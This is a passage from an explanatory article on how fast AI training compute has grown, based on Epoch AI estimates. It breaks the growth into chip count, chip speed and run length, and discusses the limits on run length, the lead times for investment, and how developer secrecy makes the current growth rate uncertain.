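All three estimates fall between the results for growth of 4 and 5 times a year. The first two models are a weak test because they were already in the data Epoch AI used to derive the rates. Grok 4 is a better test because it appeared 14 months after the analysis.

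A forecaster in mid-2020 would have known much less. Before GPT-3, training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Rounded to 3 and 7, these rates would have given forecasts that differed by a factor of 11 for GPT-4 and 19 for Gemini Ultra. The true values would have fallen between the two forecasts, but neither forecast would have been close. The frontier trend, which seems the natural choice for the largest models, would have given a forecast more than three times too high for GPT-4 and five times too high for Gemini Ultra.

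### The current rate and where it comes from

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This estimate covers the five largest language models at any time, so it is not directly comparable with the factor of 4.2 a year for frontier models of all kinds after 2018. The intervals also overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that growth has sped up again.

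Epoch AI still gives a headline growth rate of 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010, but its refit with 428 models gives 4.7 (4.3 to 5.2). The estimates in its table end in September 2025.

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018. It calculated each factor's share of the growth by dividing the logarithm of that factor's growth rate by the sum of all three logarithms.

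| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 measured directly, because Epoch AI's data has different gaps for different models, so each rate is based on a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grows by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilisation may also have risen, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI has estimates of it for only 22 models.

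Using more chips is the largest source of growth in each version of the analysis, and its share rises to about 48% among the five largest models. This supports OpenAI's 2018 view that growth came mainly from using more chips at once, although faster chips and longer runs together contributed more than half of the growth after 2018.

Training costs have risen more slowly than compute because AI chips deliver about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Fivefold annual growth in compute should therefore raise costs about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold.

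### Longer runs and longer waits

Training runs cannot get longer indefinitely. Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, so beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates this limit at about nine months. The training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020. If that continues, it would reach the limit around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029.

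If run length then stayed constant and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but the chip supply is already growing more slowly than the largest runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. If the cluster for the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of all new chips doubles roughly every two years.

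In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors would probably pay for a tenfold increase in compute, then see how much money the resulting products made before deciding on the next. The returns on a thousandfold increase were too uncertain for them to pay for it all at once. Each step would have a longer lead time than the last, because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build.

| What a developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
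|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected the cluster around 2035.

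Developers can shorten some of these delays. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may find ways to judge a model's value before its release. Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase.

The argument applies directly to a company's total compute but only indirectly to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger share of their chips. Total compute has since grown faster than the 2.2-fold rate, and its slowdown has so far been mild. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's compute tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and the company's plans imply about 2.5-fold annual growth to the end of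 2027.

### What developers no longer disclose

It is difficult to tell from public data whether training runs have kept growing since mid-2025. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026. If the record had continued to grow fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November, more than eight times the compute used to train Grok 4.

The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If each H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and utilisation is 30%, the data center could repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 days and complete a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three and a half months. But companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so this shows only that such a run is possible.

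Developers may also have chosen not to train larger models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that new methods for training models to reason gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in initial training. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have produced a 56-fold increase. The trend for the largest models was therefore a poor description of the best models in those years. Epoch AI expected compute growth to resume because companies were expanding the reasoning stage so quickly that it would soon account for a large part of the total.

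Analysts have to infer the training compute of many recent models from indirect evidence. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI estimated 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP from the likely size of related models. Even when a developer publishes the number of chips, the total also depends on how long they run. OpenAI has given a minimum of 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. At 10^15 useful operations per second each, that many GPUs would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in three months and 2.3 × 10^27 in nine.

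When even hardware details are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This works only if the models get about the same performance from the same compute, which the reasoning methods made less likely. A model that scores higher because of better training methods will appear to have used more compute than it did.

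Because of secrecy, the data also leave out models without enough public information for Epoch AI to estimate their compute. If the largest runs of 2026 are missing, the trend line ends too low. In any case, the 5-times rate seems to describe mainly the years up to 2025. Epoch AI says the trend for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. That would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth a year, but almost seven years had passed by November 2026.

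These problems barely affect the conclusion about 2018, because developers at that time still published enough detail for most estimates. They matter much more for the current rate. If the estimates drifted steadily until they were off by a factor of three after six years, the true growth rate would be about 6 times a year if they were too low, or 4.2 if they were too high, instead of 5. This modest drift would move the rate nearly to the ends of the published interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI calculated that interval only from models whose compute it could estimate, so the interval doesn't account for the models left out.
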